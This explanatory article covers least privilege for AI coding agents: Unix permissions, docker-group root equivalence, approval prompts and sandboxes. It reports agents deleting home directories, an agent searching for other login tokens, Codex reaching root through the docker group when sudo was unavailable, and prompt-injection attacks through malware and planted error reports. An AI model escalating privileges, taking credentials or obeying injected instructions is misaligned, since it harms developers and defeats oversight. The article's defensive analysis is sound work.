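# Least privilege for AI coding agents: separate user accounts, the docker group, sudo and rootless containers

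## What is least privilege, and how does an operating system apply it to a coding agent?

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads files, edits code and runs commands to carry out a developer's request. If the developer types "fix the failing test", the agent reads and edits the source files, runs the test suite and checks the output, repeating these steps until the test passes. Anthropic's Claude Code is one example. Its commands usually run on the developer's own machine, where deleting a file has the same effect as if the developer had deleted it by hand.

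Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the rights its task needs. An agent that repairs a test needs to read and write one project and run that project's tools. It does not need access to the developer's tax returns or the keys to the company's servers, or the power to replace parts of the operating system. On an ordinary developer's machine, it can nonetheless reach the tax returns and the keys, and often has that power too, because of how Unix systems such as Linux and macOS assign rights.

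### The principle

Saltzer and Schroeder listed least privilege among eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial paper on how computers control access to stored information. They wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that a program with fewer privileges can do less damage when it goes wrong. They added that if few programs hold a given right, few need auditing when somebody misuses it.

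Two of the other principles bear on coding agents. "Fail-safe defaults" means starting from no access and granting what is needed. If the designer forgets a permission, a legitimate request fails and somebody soon complains, whereas a prohibition forgotten in a system that starts from full access causes no visible failure and can leave a gap open for years. "Psychological acceptability" means that protection has to be easy enough for people to apply routinely. These two principles conflict on a developer's machine, since an agent that starts with no access will stop often to ask for more. Saltzer and Schroeder saw their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves careful review but may still be acceptable.

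Their glossary defines a "principal" as the entity to which a system grants rights. The rule covers every program and every user, but Unix applies it almost entirely to users. Its principal is the user account, the identity under which a process (a running program) acts. A program mostly runs with the rights of whichever account starts it. That was a reasonable simplification when a program did roughly what its user expected, but it fits less well when the program is a language model with access to a shell, the program that runs typed commands.

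### Users, groups and permission bits

The kernel is the core of the operating system. It controls the hardware, and every other program has to go through it to open a file, start another program or use the network. Access control on Unix therefore depends largely on the comparisons the kernel makes. The details below describe Linux, but macOS works in much the same way.

Each process has a user number and a set of group numbers, according to the Linux manual page *credentials(7)*. The kernel compares these numbers rather than names such as "alice", which are there for people to read. A process actually has several user numbers (real, effective, saved and one for the file system), but in ordinary programs they are all the same, and only the effective number matters here. The groups consist of a main group and a list of supplementary ones. A group gives several accounts the same access to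 something without giving it to everybody.

Each file, for its part, has an owner, a group and nine permission bits, in three sets of three. The first set is for the owner, the second for members of the file's group and the third for everyone else. Within each set, one bit permits reading, one permits writing and one permits execution. The Linux manual's *path_resolution(7)* gives the order in which the kernel picks a set:

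1. If the process's user number equals the file's owner, the kernel uses the owner's bits.
2. Otherwise, if one of the process's groups equals the file's group, it uses the group's bits.
3. Otherwise it uses the bits for everyone else.

Only one set of permission bits (owner, group or others) applies to a process when it accesses a file. On a directory, the execute bit lets a process pass through to reach what is inside. A process needs this permission for every directory in a path, so removing it from one directory blocks access to everything beneath, whatever the permissions on the files themselves. Deleting a file depends on write permission for the directory that holds it, not on the file's own permissions.

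A file's owner can change its permission bits, so marking a file read-only doesn't protect it from an agent running under the owner's user ID. The agent can mark the file writable again. Permission bits separate accounts, but they do very little to separate two programs running under the same account.

Root is the account with user number 0. Traditionally, according to the Linux manual's *capabilities(7)*, processes with that number bypass all the kernel's permission checks, and all other processes are fully subject to them. Linux has since divided root's power into separate units, called capabilities, so that a program can have the right to set the clock without the right to read every file. However, one capability, CAP_SYS_ADMIN, covers so much that the manual describes it as "the new root". A right is root-equivalent if it lets its holder gain all of root's powers, whether or not its name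 includes "root".

### How an agent comes by its rights

A Unix process starts another program by making a copy of itself, and the copy then loads the new program in place of the old one. The copy receives its parent's user and group IDs. According to the Linux manual, loading the new program leaves the real user ID and the supplementary groups unchanged, and normally the effective user ID too.

Suppose a developer logs in and opens a terminal, which starts a shell under her number. She starts the agent from that shell. The agent starts another shell to run a command, the command starts a test runner, and the test runner starts a dozen more processes. All of them run with her number and her groups. When one of them tries to open a file, the kernel makes the comparison described above. That comparison doesn't include whether a person typed the command or a model generated it, so the operating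 system cannot distinguish the two.

To switch to another account's user ID or remove a group from its inherited list, a process needs capabilities that root has and ordinary accounts lack. An agent running under the developer's account therefore cannot switch to another account by itself, and even a well-designed agent cannot drop the developer's dangerous group memberships when it starts. Something with higher privileges has to do that for it.

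The main exception is the set-user-ID program. An administrator can put a special mark on a program file, and according to the Linux manual's *EXECVE(2)*, a process that loads the file then takes the effective user number of the file's owner. If root owns the file, the program runs as root no matter who started it. Sudo, which lets permitted users run commands as root, depends on this mark. Such a program has to check what each user is allowed to do with it, because the kernel has already given it the owner's permissions.

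### A worked example

Suppose a developer, alice, has a Linux laptop. Her user number is 1000, and she belongs to three groups: alice, sudo and docker. On many Linux systems, members of the sudo group can run any command with sudo. Members of the docker group can send commands to Docker, a widely used tool for running containers (isolated packages of software, defined more fully below). She opens a terminal in her project, a web shop, and starts a coding agent. The agent starts a shell, which also has user number 1000 and the same three groups.

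The table shows the result of the kernel's comparison for six things on her disk, with typical settings. In the permission bits, r, w and x stand for read, write and execute, and a dash means the permission is not granted.

| File or directory | Owner, group | Bits | Set that applies | What the agent's shell may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source file in the web shop project | alice, alice | rw-r--r-- | owner | read and change it |
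| Private key for logging in to servers | alice, alice | rw------- | owner | read and change it |
| System list of accounts | root, root | rw-r--r-- | everyone else | read it |
| System file of scrambled passwords | root, shadow | rw-r----- | everyone else | nothing |
| Home directory of bob, a second user | bob, bob | rwxr-x--- | everyone else | nothing |
| Docker socket | root, docker | rw-rw---- | group | send requests to Docker |

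The agent's shell can read the web shop and every other project in alice's home directory, along with her mail, her browser's data and her keys. Starting the agent inside one project doesn't limit this. A process inherits its parent's working directory, but the kernel uses that directory only to resolve relative file names, and a full path ignores it. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which draws on the experience of the chipmaker's in-house team of attackers, singles out the directory of login keys and the small files in which projects keep access tokens. These are worth more to a thief than the source code because they give access to other machines. Once the agent's shell has alice's key, a remote server will treat it as alice, and the laptop's permission bits don't apply there.

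Its write access is nearly as broad. Besides her projects, alice owns the start-up file that her shell runs whenever she opens a terminal, the settings file for the version-control program Git, and a personal directory of programs. NVIDIA warns about all three. If an agent adds a line to the start-up file, that line runs the next time alice opens a terminal, even for work unrelated to the agent. The shell may also stop alice's other processes, because the kernel checks the same user number before letting one process send a signal to another.

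The shell cannot directly reach Bob's files, the password file or the system's own programs, so the third heading, what it may request, matters most here. It may use sudo to run a command as root, which usually requires alice's password. It may also request a container from the Docker daemon, a background service that runs as root by default. The kernel requires only membership of the docker group for this, and that membership is equivalent to root according to Docker's documentation. The shell may also open connections to almost any address on the internet. The nine permission bits don't restrict outgoing traffic, so a process that can read a secret can normally send it away.

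### Sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

Because the account alone gives the agent so much access, the remedies either change the account or further restrict the process. In a sandbox, the operating system limits which files and network resources a process can reach. A sandboxed process can run under alice's user ID and still have no access to most of her home directory. Any process it starts inherits the same limits.

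A container is a group of processes with its own view of the file system, running processes and network. NIST (2017), the American standards institute, describes containers as operating-system virtualization combined with software packaging, meaning that a program is packaged with the libraries it needs. All containers on the same host (the machine and operating system they run on) share its kernel.

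A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs a complete operating system with its own kernel. A layer of software called a hypervisor sits between that kernel and the real hardware. Containers share one kernel that does all the isolating, as O'Reilly's *Working with Docker Containers* explains, so a flaw in that kernel may let a process out. A virtual machine's kernel can have a flaw without directly exposing the host. Anthropic cautions in its guidance on deploying Claude Code securely that virtual machines are not automatically safer than every alternative, because the hypervisor and the devices it imitates can have flaws too.

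### Three ways for harm to arise

The simplest way an agent can cause harm is by running a mistaken command. The model misreads the request or the state of the disk and deletes a directory it should have left alone. How much alice can lose depends on what the agent has permission to write to, and she can often restore what was lost from a recent backup that the agent can't reach.

Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that makes it follow someone else's instructions. Anthropic gives the example of a project's README, the introductory file that an agent will naturally read first. NVIDIA adds proposed code changes, a repository's history and replies from outside tools. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that current language models enforce no boundary between instructions and data within a prompt. SQL injection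 is an older attack in which text that a visitor enters on a website runs as a database command. Programmers learned to prevent it reliably, but prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the same way, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*. Anthropic says it designs its models to resist such text, but it still recommends controls outside the model. Against prompt injection, limiting what the agent can read and send matters as much as limiting what it can write, because a backup can't undo the theft of a key.

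Malicious code in a package can run even if the model makes no mistake and receives no hidden instruction. If somebody has planted hostile code in a library that the project uses, alice's agent can run it by installing the library or running the tests. These are ordinary commands, and alice would take the same risk by typing them herself. A check built into the agent can inspect a command before it starts, but NVIDIA notes that once a subprocess takes over, the agent can neither see nor control it. When the subprocess tries to open something, the kernel still checks alice's user ID, her groups and any sandbox she has put around the agent.

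## Why do coding agents usually run under the developer's own account?

A coding agent gets the developer's rights by default. When alice, the developer in the example above, starts an agent from her shell, it inherits her rights like any other program. Giving it a separate account would take work before it could run its first command. In *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can*, Heaton (2026) writes that the agent gets no account of its own and "runs as you". Heaton, whose consultancy sells reviews of such access, thinks this was reasonable while alice was the only one using her rights, but less reasonable for an agent that is open to prompt injection.

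The inheritance also makes an agent useful within minutes of installation. Suppose alice asks it to fix a failing test in her web shop. To run the test, the agent needs the right version of the programming language, the shop's libraries, a test database on her machine and the password for that database. To fetch a missing library, it may also need her login to the company's private package store. Alice set all this up over months, mostly in her home directory, and has probably forgotten some of it. An agent running under her account finds everything in place, whereas under a new account the test would fail for reasons unrelated to the bug, and alice would spend the afternoon copying settings across.

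### OpenAI's reason for staying on the laptop

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a built-in sandbox and runs its commands in the developer's existing environment rather than in a container or virtual machine. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* (November 2026) explains this choice. Many developers customize their laptops and change the setup on a whim. Reproducing that setup in a Docker container can take work, and some tasks still depend on tools that run on the host.

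If alice packages the web shop in a container and later upgrades the programming language on her laptop, she has to upgrade it in the container too, or the agent will test against a version she no longer uses. Apple's tools for building iPhone apps run on macOS, but Docker's containers on a Mac normally run Linux, so an agent in a Linux container can't use those tools.

OpenAI made a similar choice inside Codex's sandbox. By default, Codex's commands can write only within the workspace (the directory the agent is meant to work in) and can't use the network, but they can read nearly everything the developer's account can. Compilers and build tools need libraries and configuration from outside the project, so restricting reads to the workspace "would break many ordinary workflows". OpenAI concedes that sensitive files elsewhere, such as settings files containing keys, may remain readable.

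This compatibility argument is fairly good, but it shows only that a compiler needs the system's libraries, not that the agent needs everything it can read. Still, every laptop is set up differently, so a vendor can't know in advance which files a build will use.

### Approval prompts in place of limits

If the agent keeps the developer's rights, something else has to stop it from misusing them. Vendors relied on the developer to do this through approval prompts, in which the agent asks a person to allow a command before it runs. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes Claude Code as read-only by default, meaning that it asked before changing a file or running a command, except for a few commands that Anthropic considered safe.

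Once alice approves a command, it runs with all of her account's permissions. The approval step therefore follows Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults only on the surface, in that the agent may not change anything until someone agrees. Alice also sees very little of what she is approving. The prompt for running the web shop's tests is one line long, but the tests may load code by hundreds of people she has never met, and she can't learn from that line what the code does.

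Careful reading is also hard to sustain. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex in use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720 would have stopped to wait for a person. The paper reports that users who tire of these interruptions switch to a mode without limits or approve commands they don't fully understand. Others write standing rules that are far too broad. A "sizable minority" of OpenAI's own users allowed every command that begins with "python". Since a Python program can do anything that alice's account can do, such a rule removes the check almost entirely.

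In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, written for Cursor, another maker of coding agents, Gomes and McPeak also report that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, calls approving every action "a terrible way to work" and says that many people give their agents full access and hope for the best. All three companies were introducing alternatives to prompts (automated reviewers at OpenAI and Cursor, sandbox tools at Willison's firm), so they had a reason to stress the problem.

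### How often developers say yes

Anthropic has published the most detailed counts. The 93% figure below comes from its article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and the other figures come from its later article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

| What Anthropic counted among Claude Code users | Result |
|---|---|
| Approval prompts accepted, earlier count | 93% |
| Approval prompts accepted, count published in August 2026 | 97% |
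| Proposed plans that users rejected | 39% |
| Interactive sessions that began with prompts switched off | 25% |
| Users who had ever switched prompts off, or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Active command-line users who had written a rule allowing shell commands, June 2026 | 49.5% |

Anthropic gives no sample sizes for these percentages, and the two acceptance rates may not be comparable, so they don't show that acceptance rose. Of the hand-written rules in the last row, Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which it considers "essentially equivalent in practice". The share of users with hand-written rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

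An acceptance rate of 97% doesn't prove that users are careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 97% of commands were harmless. The rejection rate for plans is more suggestive, because it shows that the same users reject an agent's proposals when they can evaluate them. But a study would have to show people dangerous commands to find out whether they notice them.

Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the answer. Approving the command had no harmful effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

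We would expect this decline if people stop reading the prompts because the answer has always been yes, but there are other possible explanations. Anthropic doesn't state whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Testers may also have been less careful because none of their own files were at risk, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. Even allowing generously for all this, 17% is a poor result for a control that was supposed to replace limits on the agent's rights.

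Anthropic concluded that a program should do most of the reviewing. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans have sent commands to an automated check unless the user had chosen another setting. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. In an earlier evaluation by Anthropic, it blocked 83% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user authorised. That may well be better than a tired human, but it doesn't change which account the agent uses. A command that gets past the check, like one that alice approves, still runs with all her rights.

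### Fewer prompts in a sandbox

Limiting what a command can reach also reduces the number of prompts, because fewer commands need approval. In October 2025 Anthropic reported that running Claude Code's commands in a sandbox reduced approval prompts by 84%.

Anthropic says only that it measured the 84% drop in prompts "in our internal usage". It doesn't say how many developers or sessions it included, what period it covered or how it counted. The drop could be per session, per command or per day, and the people who used the sandbox may have been doing different work from those who didn't. Anthropic's engineers also probably know the tool's settings better than most customers do.

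In OpenAI's snapshot, 92.8% of Codex's actions stayed inside the sandbox, which lends Anthropic's figure some indirect support. OpenAI's number is the share of actions that needed no decision, while Anthropic's is a drop in prompts from a starting point it doesn't specify. Still, both suggest that most of what an agent does on an ordinary project fits within fairly tight limits.

The 84% measures the reduction in prompts, not in harm. Alice might pay more attention to each prompt when there are fewer, and the tester study allows a rough guess at how much. Suppose she would have faced 100 prompts in a long session and now faces 16. If she behaves like the testers, a dangerous request is now more likely to reach her early in the session, when she blocks about 17% of them, than later, when she blocks about 5%. Even at the higher rate she would approve roughly five out of six, so most of a sandbox's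 benefit must come from what it blocks without asking her.

In its account of the automated check, Anthropic calls sandboxes "high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network or the host breaks the isolation. A developer who has to adjust the settings repeatedly may well switch the sandbox off, and the agent then has all of her permissions again.

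### What the broad rights have cost

On 8 December 2025 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted their home directory. According to a Docker blog post, the developer had asked the agent to clean up packages in an old project. The agent issued a deletion command that listed three directories in the project, followed by the home directory. The developer lost documents, photographs, years of project files and the stored passwords that other programs used to log in. Nothing was recoverable because of the way modern Macs clear deleted data from their drives.

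Docker sells a product, Docker Sandboxes, that would have kept the home directory out of the agent's reach. In its post, Docker presents switched-off prompts as a large part of the problem but never states outright whether this developer had switched them off. The case shows how much an agent with the developer's rights can destroy with one command, but not whether a prompt would have helped.

In October 2025, Mike Wolak, a developer working on Ubuntu Linux, reported to Anthropic that Claude Code had run a deletion starting from the top of the file system. He had not turned off permission prompts. The kernel protected root's files, so the log contained thousands of "Permission denied" messages for system directories, but every file that belonged to Wolak's account was deleted. Docker blames Claude Code's permission system for not recognising, before he approved the command, how much it would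 delete.

OpenAI's Codex has made a similar mistake. In July 2026, *Будьте обрежені*, a Ukrainian article on 24tv.ua relaying a report by the technology site Neowin, described Codex wiping home directories while trying to set up a temporary folder. This happened when users had given Codex full access and turned off the automated review. An OpenAI manager acknowledged the fault, called it very rare and promised further safeguards.

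Lost files are the most visible harm, but an agent with the developer's keys can also do damage beyond the laptop. Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which Claude took more initiative than its user wanted. In one, the agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster. In another, it tried to change the structure of a production database. In a third case, adapted from the same log, an agent hit a login error and began searching settings files for other tokens. None of these cases involved an attacker. If the agent in the third case had been given only the credentials for its task, it would have found no other tokens to try.

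Attackers have tried to exploit the access that locally installed coding agents have. In August 2025 somebody planted malware in Nx, a tool for building and testing large software projects. @IT's *「本番データベースが消えた」だけじゃない、AIコーディングエージェントがやらかした暴走“6選* (2026), a Japanese article that summarises another of Docker's blog posts, says the malware checked whether the victim had a coding agent installed. If so, it instructed the agent to look for GitHub tokens and login keys, which the malware then sent out. The article doesn't report how many victims there were or how often the agents complied.

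Malware running under alice's account can read her keys without an agent's help. The agent made the search more convenient but added no rights. Restricting just the agent would therefore have helped only if the agent, rather than alice herself, had installed the infected package.

Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* describes a 2026 prompt injection test in which Tenet Security placed instructions in the error reports that agents fetch from Sentry, a widely used service for tracking software faults. When a developer asked the agent to fix outstanding errors, the agent could mistake the planted text for Sentry's own advice and run the recommended code with the developer's full privileges. Tenet tried this on more than 100 real targets and reported an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Telling the agents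 to ignore untrusted data didn't prevent the attack. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations whose set-up would accept such reports from an outsider.

The 2,388 figure counts organisations that were exposed, not ones that were attacked. The magazine doesn't explain whether the 85% is a share of targets or of attempts, or whether the developers had approval prompts turned on. Tenet sells security for AI agents, so it benefits from a high figure.

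Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, got very different results in a test that Anthropic paid for and did well in. It ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each in July 2026 versions of Claude Code and Codex. With no checks on, the attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and in 0.09% on average against Anthropic's latest models. The scenarios differed from Tenet's, and the attacks' developers had tuned them against an older Claude model. Success rates thus range from under 0.1% to 85%, depending heavily on the model and the attack. The consequences of a successful attack vary much less, because the code runs with whatever rights the agent had.

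All of these are individual cases or staged tests, and nobody has published how many ordinary sessions pass without trouble. The closest available figures come from Anthropic, which examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was as serious as deleting production data. A model graded the sessions. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, the percentages for all sessions must be far lower if flagging works at all.

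### The case for the default

Millions of developers accept these risks, partly because running the agent under their own account is fast. Alice starts the agent in her working directory, sees its edits in her open editor, and can run the result immediately. With a container or a second account, she has to set up file sharing and permissions so that she and the agent can both see and change the files. That setup can take longer than a ten-minute repair.

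Running the agent under alice's own account also lets it test the code with her tools and settings, so a pass means that the code works on her machine. A container that differs slightly can hide a fault or produce one that doesn't exist, and she may not find out until she has trusted the result. But the web shop will eventually run on a server, which probably resembles a clean container more than it resembles a laptop with years of accumulated settings.

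The default also leaves one person responsible for the machine. Alice chose the agent, gave it the task and owns the files, so nobody has to review and eventually remove a second account's access. GitHub relies on this view. Heaton reports that Adversa AI, a security research firm, got GitHub's command-line agent to leak a file of production secrets by having it read a single web page. GitHub declined to treat this as a vulnerability, saying the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content.

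That is a lot to ask of alice. According to Adversa, one model carried out the attack in half of the attempts and two others refused it, and a user who leaves the choice of model on automatic doesn't see which one is running. A shared account also makes it harder to establish what happened. The operating system can't distinguish the agent's commands from alice's, so although she is clearly responsible for any damage, she may be unable to tell which of them caused it.

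Running an agent on the laptop makes most sense when tasks are short and the developer is sitting in front of it. Agents increasingly work for hours or days, so she has to keep the machine running even when nobody is there to answer prompts. In June 2026 OpenAI was acquiring Ona, a company that runs agents in cloud sandboxes. Techzine's *As Anthropic claims the enterprise, OpenAI fights back with Ona deal* describes multi-day tasks as ill-suited to local hardware, and Ona's sandboxes keep working after the developer's machine shuts down. OpenAI thus defends running Codex in the existing environment on the laptop while preparing to run its longest tasks elsewhere. An agent in the cloud doesn't start with alice's tools and logins, so somebody has to choose which ones to give it.

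## Why does membership of the docker group amount to root access?

When alice's coding agent needs a database for the web shop's tests, Docker is usually the quickest way to get one. The agent runs one short command, which starts a database in a container within seconds. Alice doesn't have to type a password, because she belongs to the docker group. The same membership would let the agent read or change any file on the laptop, including files that belong to root or bob. This access follows from how Docker divides its work between a small program that alice runs and a large one that root runs, so it is not a bug that a future version will fix.

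### One request from start to finish

The small program is the Docker client, which starts whenever alice or her agent types a `docker` command. It has alice's user number and doesn't create containers itself. It passes the job to the Docker daemon, which runs as root by default. For the test database, the exchange goes like this:

1. The client turns the command into a request. The request names an image (the packaged files from which a container starts), the program to run, and any directories on the host that the container should share.
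2. The client opens the Docker socket, the special file through which programs send requests to the daemon. The kernel lets it connect because alice is in the socket's group.
3. The daemon carries out the request with root's rights. It fetches the image if the laptop doesn't have it, sets up the container's separate view of the system and attaches the shared directories.
4. The daemon starts the database. Unless the image or the request names another user, the new process has user number 0, and in Docker's default configuration number 0 inside a container is also number 0 on the host.

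The kernel checks alice's identity only when the client opens the socket. After that, root's processes do the work, so the kernel checks file permissions against root's user ID. By default, the daemon adds no check of its own, so anyone who can connect can make any request. An administrator can add a plugin that inspects requests and refuses some of them.

Early versions of Docker took requests on a network port that was open only to programs on the same machine. Docker replaced the port with the socket in version 0.5.2, partly because a malicious web page could make the user's browser send requests to the port. File permissions can also limit who opens a socket, and Docker uses the docker group for this. Anyone in the group can still send the daemon any request.

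### Why the container's isolation doesn't help

Containers often share directories with the host. A container that runs alice's tests needs access to her source code, and a database usually keeps its data in a directory that outlasts the container. Whoever requests the container chooses the directory, and Docker doesn't limit what the container may do with it. Docker's documentation gives the extreme case, in which a container shares the host's root directory (`/`) and can change the host's files "without any restriction".

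On Linux, that is enough to control the machine. The list of accounts, the passwords, the rules for sudo and the programs that root runs at start-up are all files. A member of the docker group doesn't need to log in as root to change them, because a root process will do it on request. A user reported this as a bug in Arch Linux's *[docker] Unintended/unexpected privilege escalation to root privilege* (2014), and a maintainer closed the report as "Not a bug", because access to the group or the socket is root access on the host.

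Containers isolate the programs inside them. Docker gives each container its own view of the system. It also removes many of root's capabilities by default, so root in a container is weaker than root on the host. If alice's tests load a hostile library inside a container, these measures make it much harder for the library to reach the rest of her laptop.

A container's restrictions don't limit whoever writes the request to start it, because the request sets them. That person can share a wider host directory with the container and restore capabilities that Docker would otherwise remove. Docker compares this with virtual machines, where the host's owner can also share the whole disk with a guest. The comparison is fair, but a member of the docker group can share the disk without owning the host.

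Docker also warns that a web server creating containers must check the details of each request carefully, or a malicious visitor could get it to create a container of the visitor's choosing. A coding agent is in much the same position, because the model composes the request, possibly after reading a README or an error report that somebody else wrote.

### How accounts end up in the group

In late May 2026, a user reported that Codex had obtained root through the docker group on a machine where it couldn't use sudo. On the discussion site Hacker News, thunderbong shared the report in *Codex just found a "workaround" of not having sudo on my PC*. What the user had asked Codex to do remains unknown, and one commenter thought this mattered a great deal. The commenter thought root access might be fair enough if the user had wanted files restored from a backup, but saw real danger if Codex had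 been looking for a bug and had merely come across a file it couldn't change, because an agent that does this unasked for its user would also do it for a prompt injection.

Installing Docker on Linux doesn't normally add anyone to the docker group. When Alice installs it and runs her first command, she gets an error because she doesn't have permission to connect to the Docker daemon (Baeldung, a programming tutorial site, reproduces the error). To avoid this, she can either type sudo before every Docker command or add her account to the group once. Docker explains how to join the group on a separate page of optional steps, with a warning that the group "grants root-level privileges to the user".

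People join the docker group mostly for practical reasons. Typing a password is tedious for someone who starts and stops containers all day, and a script that calls Docker may have no way to ask for one. Delinea, which sells software for controlling privileged access, tells customers in *Docker Configuration* to add their user to the group so that a setup script can run Docker commands without sudo. Coding agents are another reason, because an agent can't type the user's password.

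Docker's warning about the group is hard to miss, but some users apparently misunderstand it. In the discussion of the Codex report, one commenter said that a warning had appeared every time he tried to install Docker. Another replied that most people install it as one of many steps in running a project and can't become experts in every tool they need. A commenter who had worked with many senior engineers remembered some who read Docker's explanation and still didn't realise that group membership amounts to root access, because they took containers to be isolated. These are only anecdotes, but the mistake is natural, since isolation is what most people know about containers and the programs inside them are isolated.

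### The Omarchy default

Omarchy is a version of Arch Linux for software developers, with editors, Docker and AI tools either installed or easy to add. Until August 2026, it automatically added the account it created for the desktop user to the docker group. According to the Italian technology site IlSoftware.it, every version before 4.0.1 did this, over a period of more than a year. It can't have been much more, since David Heinemeier Hansson first released Omarchy in June 2025.

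The researcher who found the problem checked the processes in a running desktop session and saw that practically all the ordinary programs had inherited the docker group from it. A browser, an editor, a package install script and a coding agent could all send requests to the daemon, even if the user had never typed a Docker command. To demonstrate the effect, the researcher used the daemon to read the system's file of hashed passwords, which the desktop account can't open directly. IlSoftware.it describes no real attack that used the default.

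Many developers have added their own accounts to the docker group, but those who follow Docker's instructions see a warning first and can decide against it. Omarchy added users to the group by default, without giving them that warning or choice. In March 2026, its *Security* page covered disk encryption and the firewall, including extra rules to keep containers from being accidentally exposed to the internet. It did not mention the docker group, so users could read the whole page without learning that their desktop account was root-equivalent.

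Omarchy 4.0.1 leaves the user out of the docker group. IlSoftware.it reports that the manual now states this and tells users to run Docker through sudo, while graphical tools ask for authorisation when they need the daemon. Users can restore the old arrangement under "Sudoless Docker" in the security settings, after a warning. One Happy Fellow, a blogger who is very critical of the project, writes that Hansson promoted his security team's work on a recent minor release with a long list of resolved issues. The blogger takes the length of the list as evidence of how weak the system was to begin with. That is possible, but a project that has just started to look for such problems would also produce a long list.

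The default mattered more because Omarchy is meant for running AI agents. Before version 4.0 came out, Rudra reported on the Linux site It's FOSS that the release would build AI agents into the distribution. Version 4.5, which followed in November, still includes Docker and opens the user's chosen agent with one keystroke. In the announcement, Omarchy (2026) calls itself "the agentic OS". Under the old default, each of those agents could have gained root access from the moment it started.

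### Does root matter on a one-person laptop?

Some developers aren't worried by this, because Alice is the only person who uses her laptop and her account already owns everything of value on it. Madaidan's Insecurities, a website that criticises the security of desktop Linux, similarly describes any program a user runs under the traditional arrangement as having complete access to all the data in the same account. A program therefore doesn't need root access to steal Alice's keys. It could also delete her photographs, which are harder to replace than Linux, which she can reinstall in an afternoon.

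The second part of the objection is that alice may be able to become root even without the docker group. In July 2026 The Hacker News' *Ubuntu snap-confine Flaw Could Give Local Users Root on Default Desktop Installs* (2026) reported a flaw that could give any ordinary user full control of default installations of Ubuntu Desktop 24.04, 25.10 and 26.04. A few months earlier, Schneier on Security's *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability* (2026) discussed another such flaw, whose exploit worked unmodified on most major distributions. On a laptop that has missed an update, an ordinary user may therefore be able to gain root whether or not they are in the docker group.

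The objection is right about theft and lost documents, since deleting the home directories in the earlier cases didn't require root. But according to Schneier on Security, root also lets somebody who can already run code as an ordinary user read every file, install backdoors and watch every process. That makes cleaning up much harder. If hostile code has run only as alice, she can log in under another account and inspect what it did, with some confidence in the tools she uses. If it has had root, it may have altered those tools and the system's logs, so she can't rely on anything short of a complete reinstallation. The files of any other users on the machine, such as bob, are exposed as well.

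Membership of the docker group also makes ordinary accidents worse. In Mike Wolak's case, the system files survived because the kernel blocked their deletion. It would block few such deletions if they ran as root inside a container that shares the host's whole disk.

The flaws are also a weaker argument than they seem, because an update closes them and using one takes an exploit, which a well-behaved model might refuse to write or run. Membership of the docker group doesn't expire, and using it to get root takes no exploit. Coding agents routinely start containers with shared directories, so there is little reason for the model or an automated reviewer to block this. Another commenter on the Codex report said that a typical developer's Linux machine has plenty of ways to get root, and that agents shouldn't use any of them unprompted. That is reasonable to ask of an agent, but alice can't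 enforce it while her account is in the docker group.

What decides the matter is whether alice means to confine the agent at all.

If a developer runs the agent without limits under her own account, leaving the docker group improves security only a little. If she gives the agent a separate account to keep it out of her home directory, adding that account to the docker group lets the agent read the directory anyway. A sandbox fails in the same way if the agent can reach the Docker socket from inside it, because the daemon starts the container outside the sandbox.

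### Docker Desktop keeps the daemon in a virtual machine

Everything so far concerns Docker Engine, the version that runs directly on Linux. Docker Desktop, a graphical application for Windows, macOS and Linux, runs the daemon inside a Linux virtual machine. Windows and macOS need the virtual machine because Linux containers need a Linux kernel. The Linux edition also uses a virtual machine, so the ArchWiki lists support for KVM, the Linux kernel's virtualization feature, as a requirement.

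Root in a container is then root in the virtual machine, which has its own disk. Files from the laptop are available there only through a file-sharing service that runs with alice's permissions. The agent can therefore share her project or her login keys with a container, but not the system's password file, because alice can't read that file herself. The agent ends up with roughly the access it had before it used Docker, which protects the operating system and bob but leaves alice's home directory as exposed as before.

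The virtual machine has had flaws of its own. The German article *Docker Desktop CVE* describes one in the machine's file-handling component. It affected versions up to 4.61.0 on all three operating systems, and Docker fixed it in 4.62.0. The official description doesn't specify how much an attacker could gain. The article correctly argues that Docker Desktop's extra layer gives Linux users more parts that can fail than Docker Engine does, but with Docker Engine a member of the docker group can get root access without exploiting any flaw.

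Installing Docker Desktop doesn't remove Docker Engine. The two can run side by side, and if Alice is still in the docker group, the agent can still reach the daemon that runs as root on her laptop. Rootless Docker avoids this problem without a virtual machine by running the daemon under her own account. *The docker group is root* explains that even a container that shares the whole disk then gets only the access she already has.

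### Checking and removing membership

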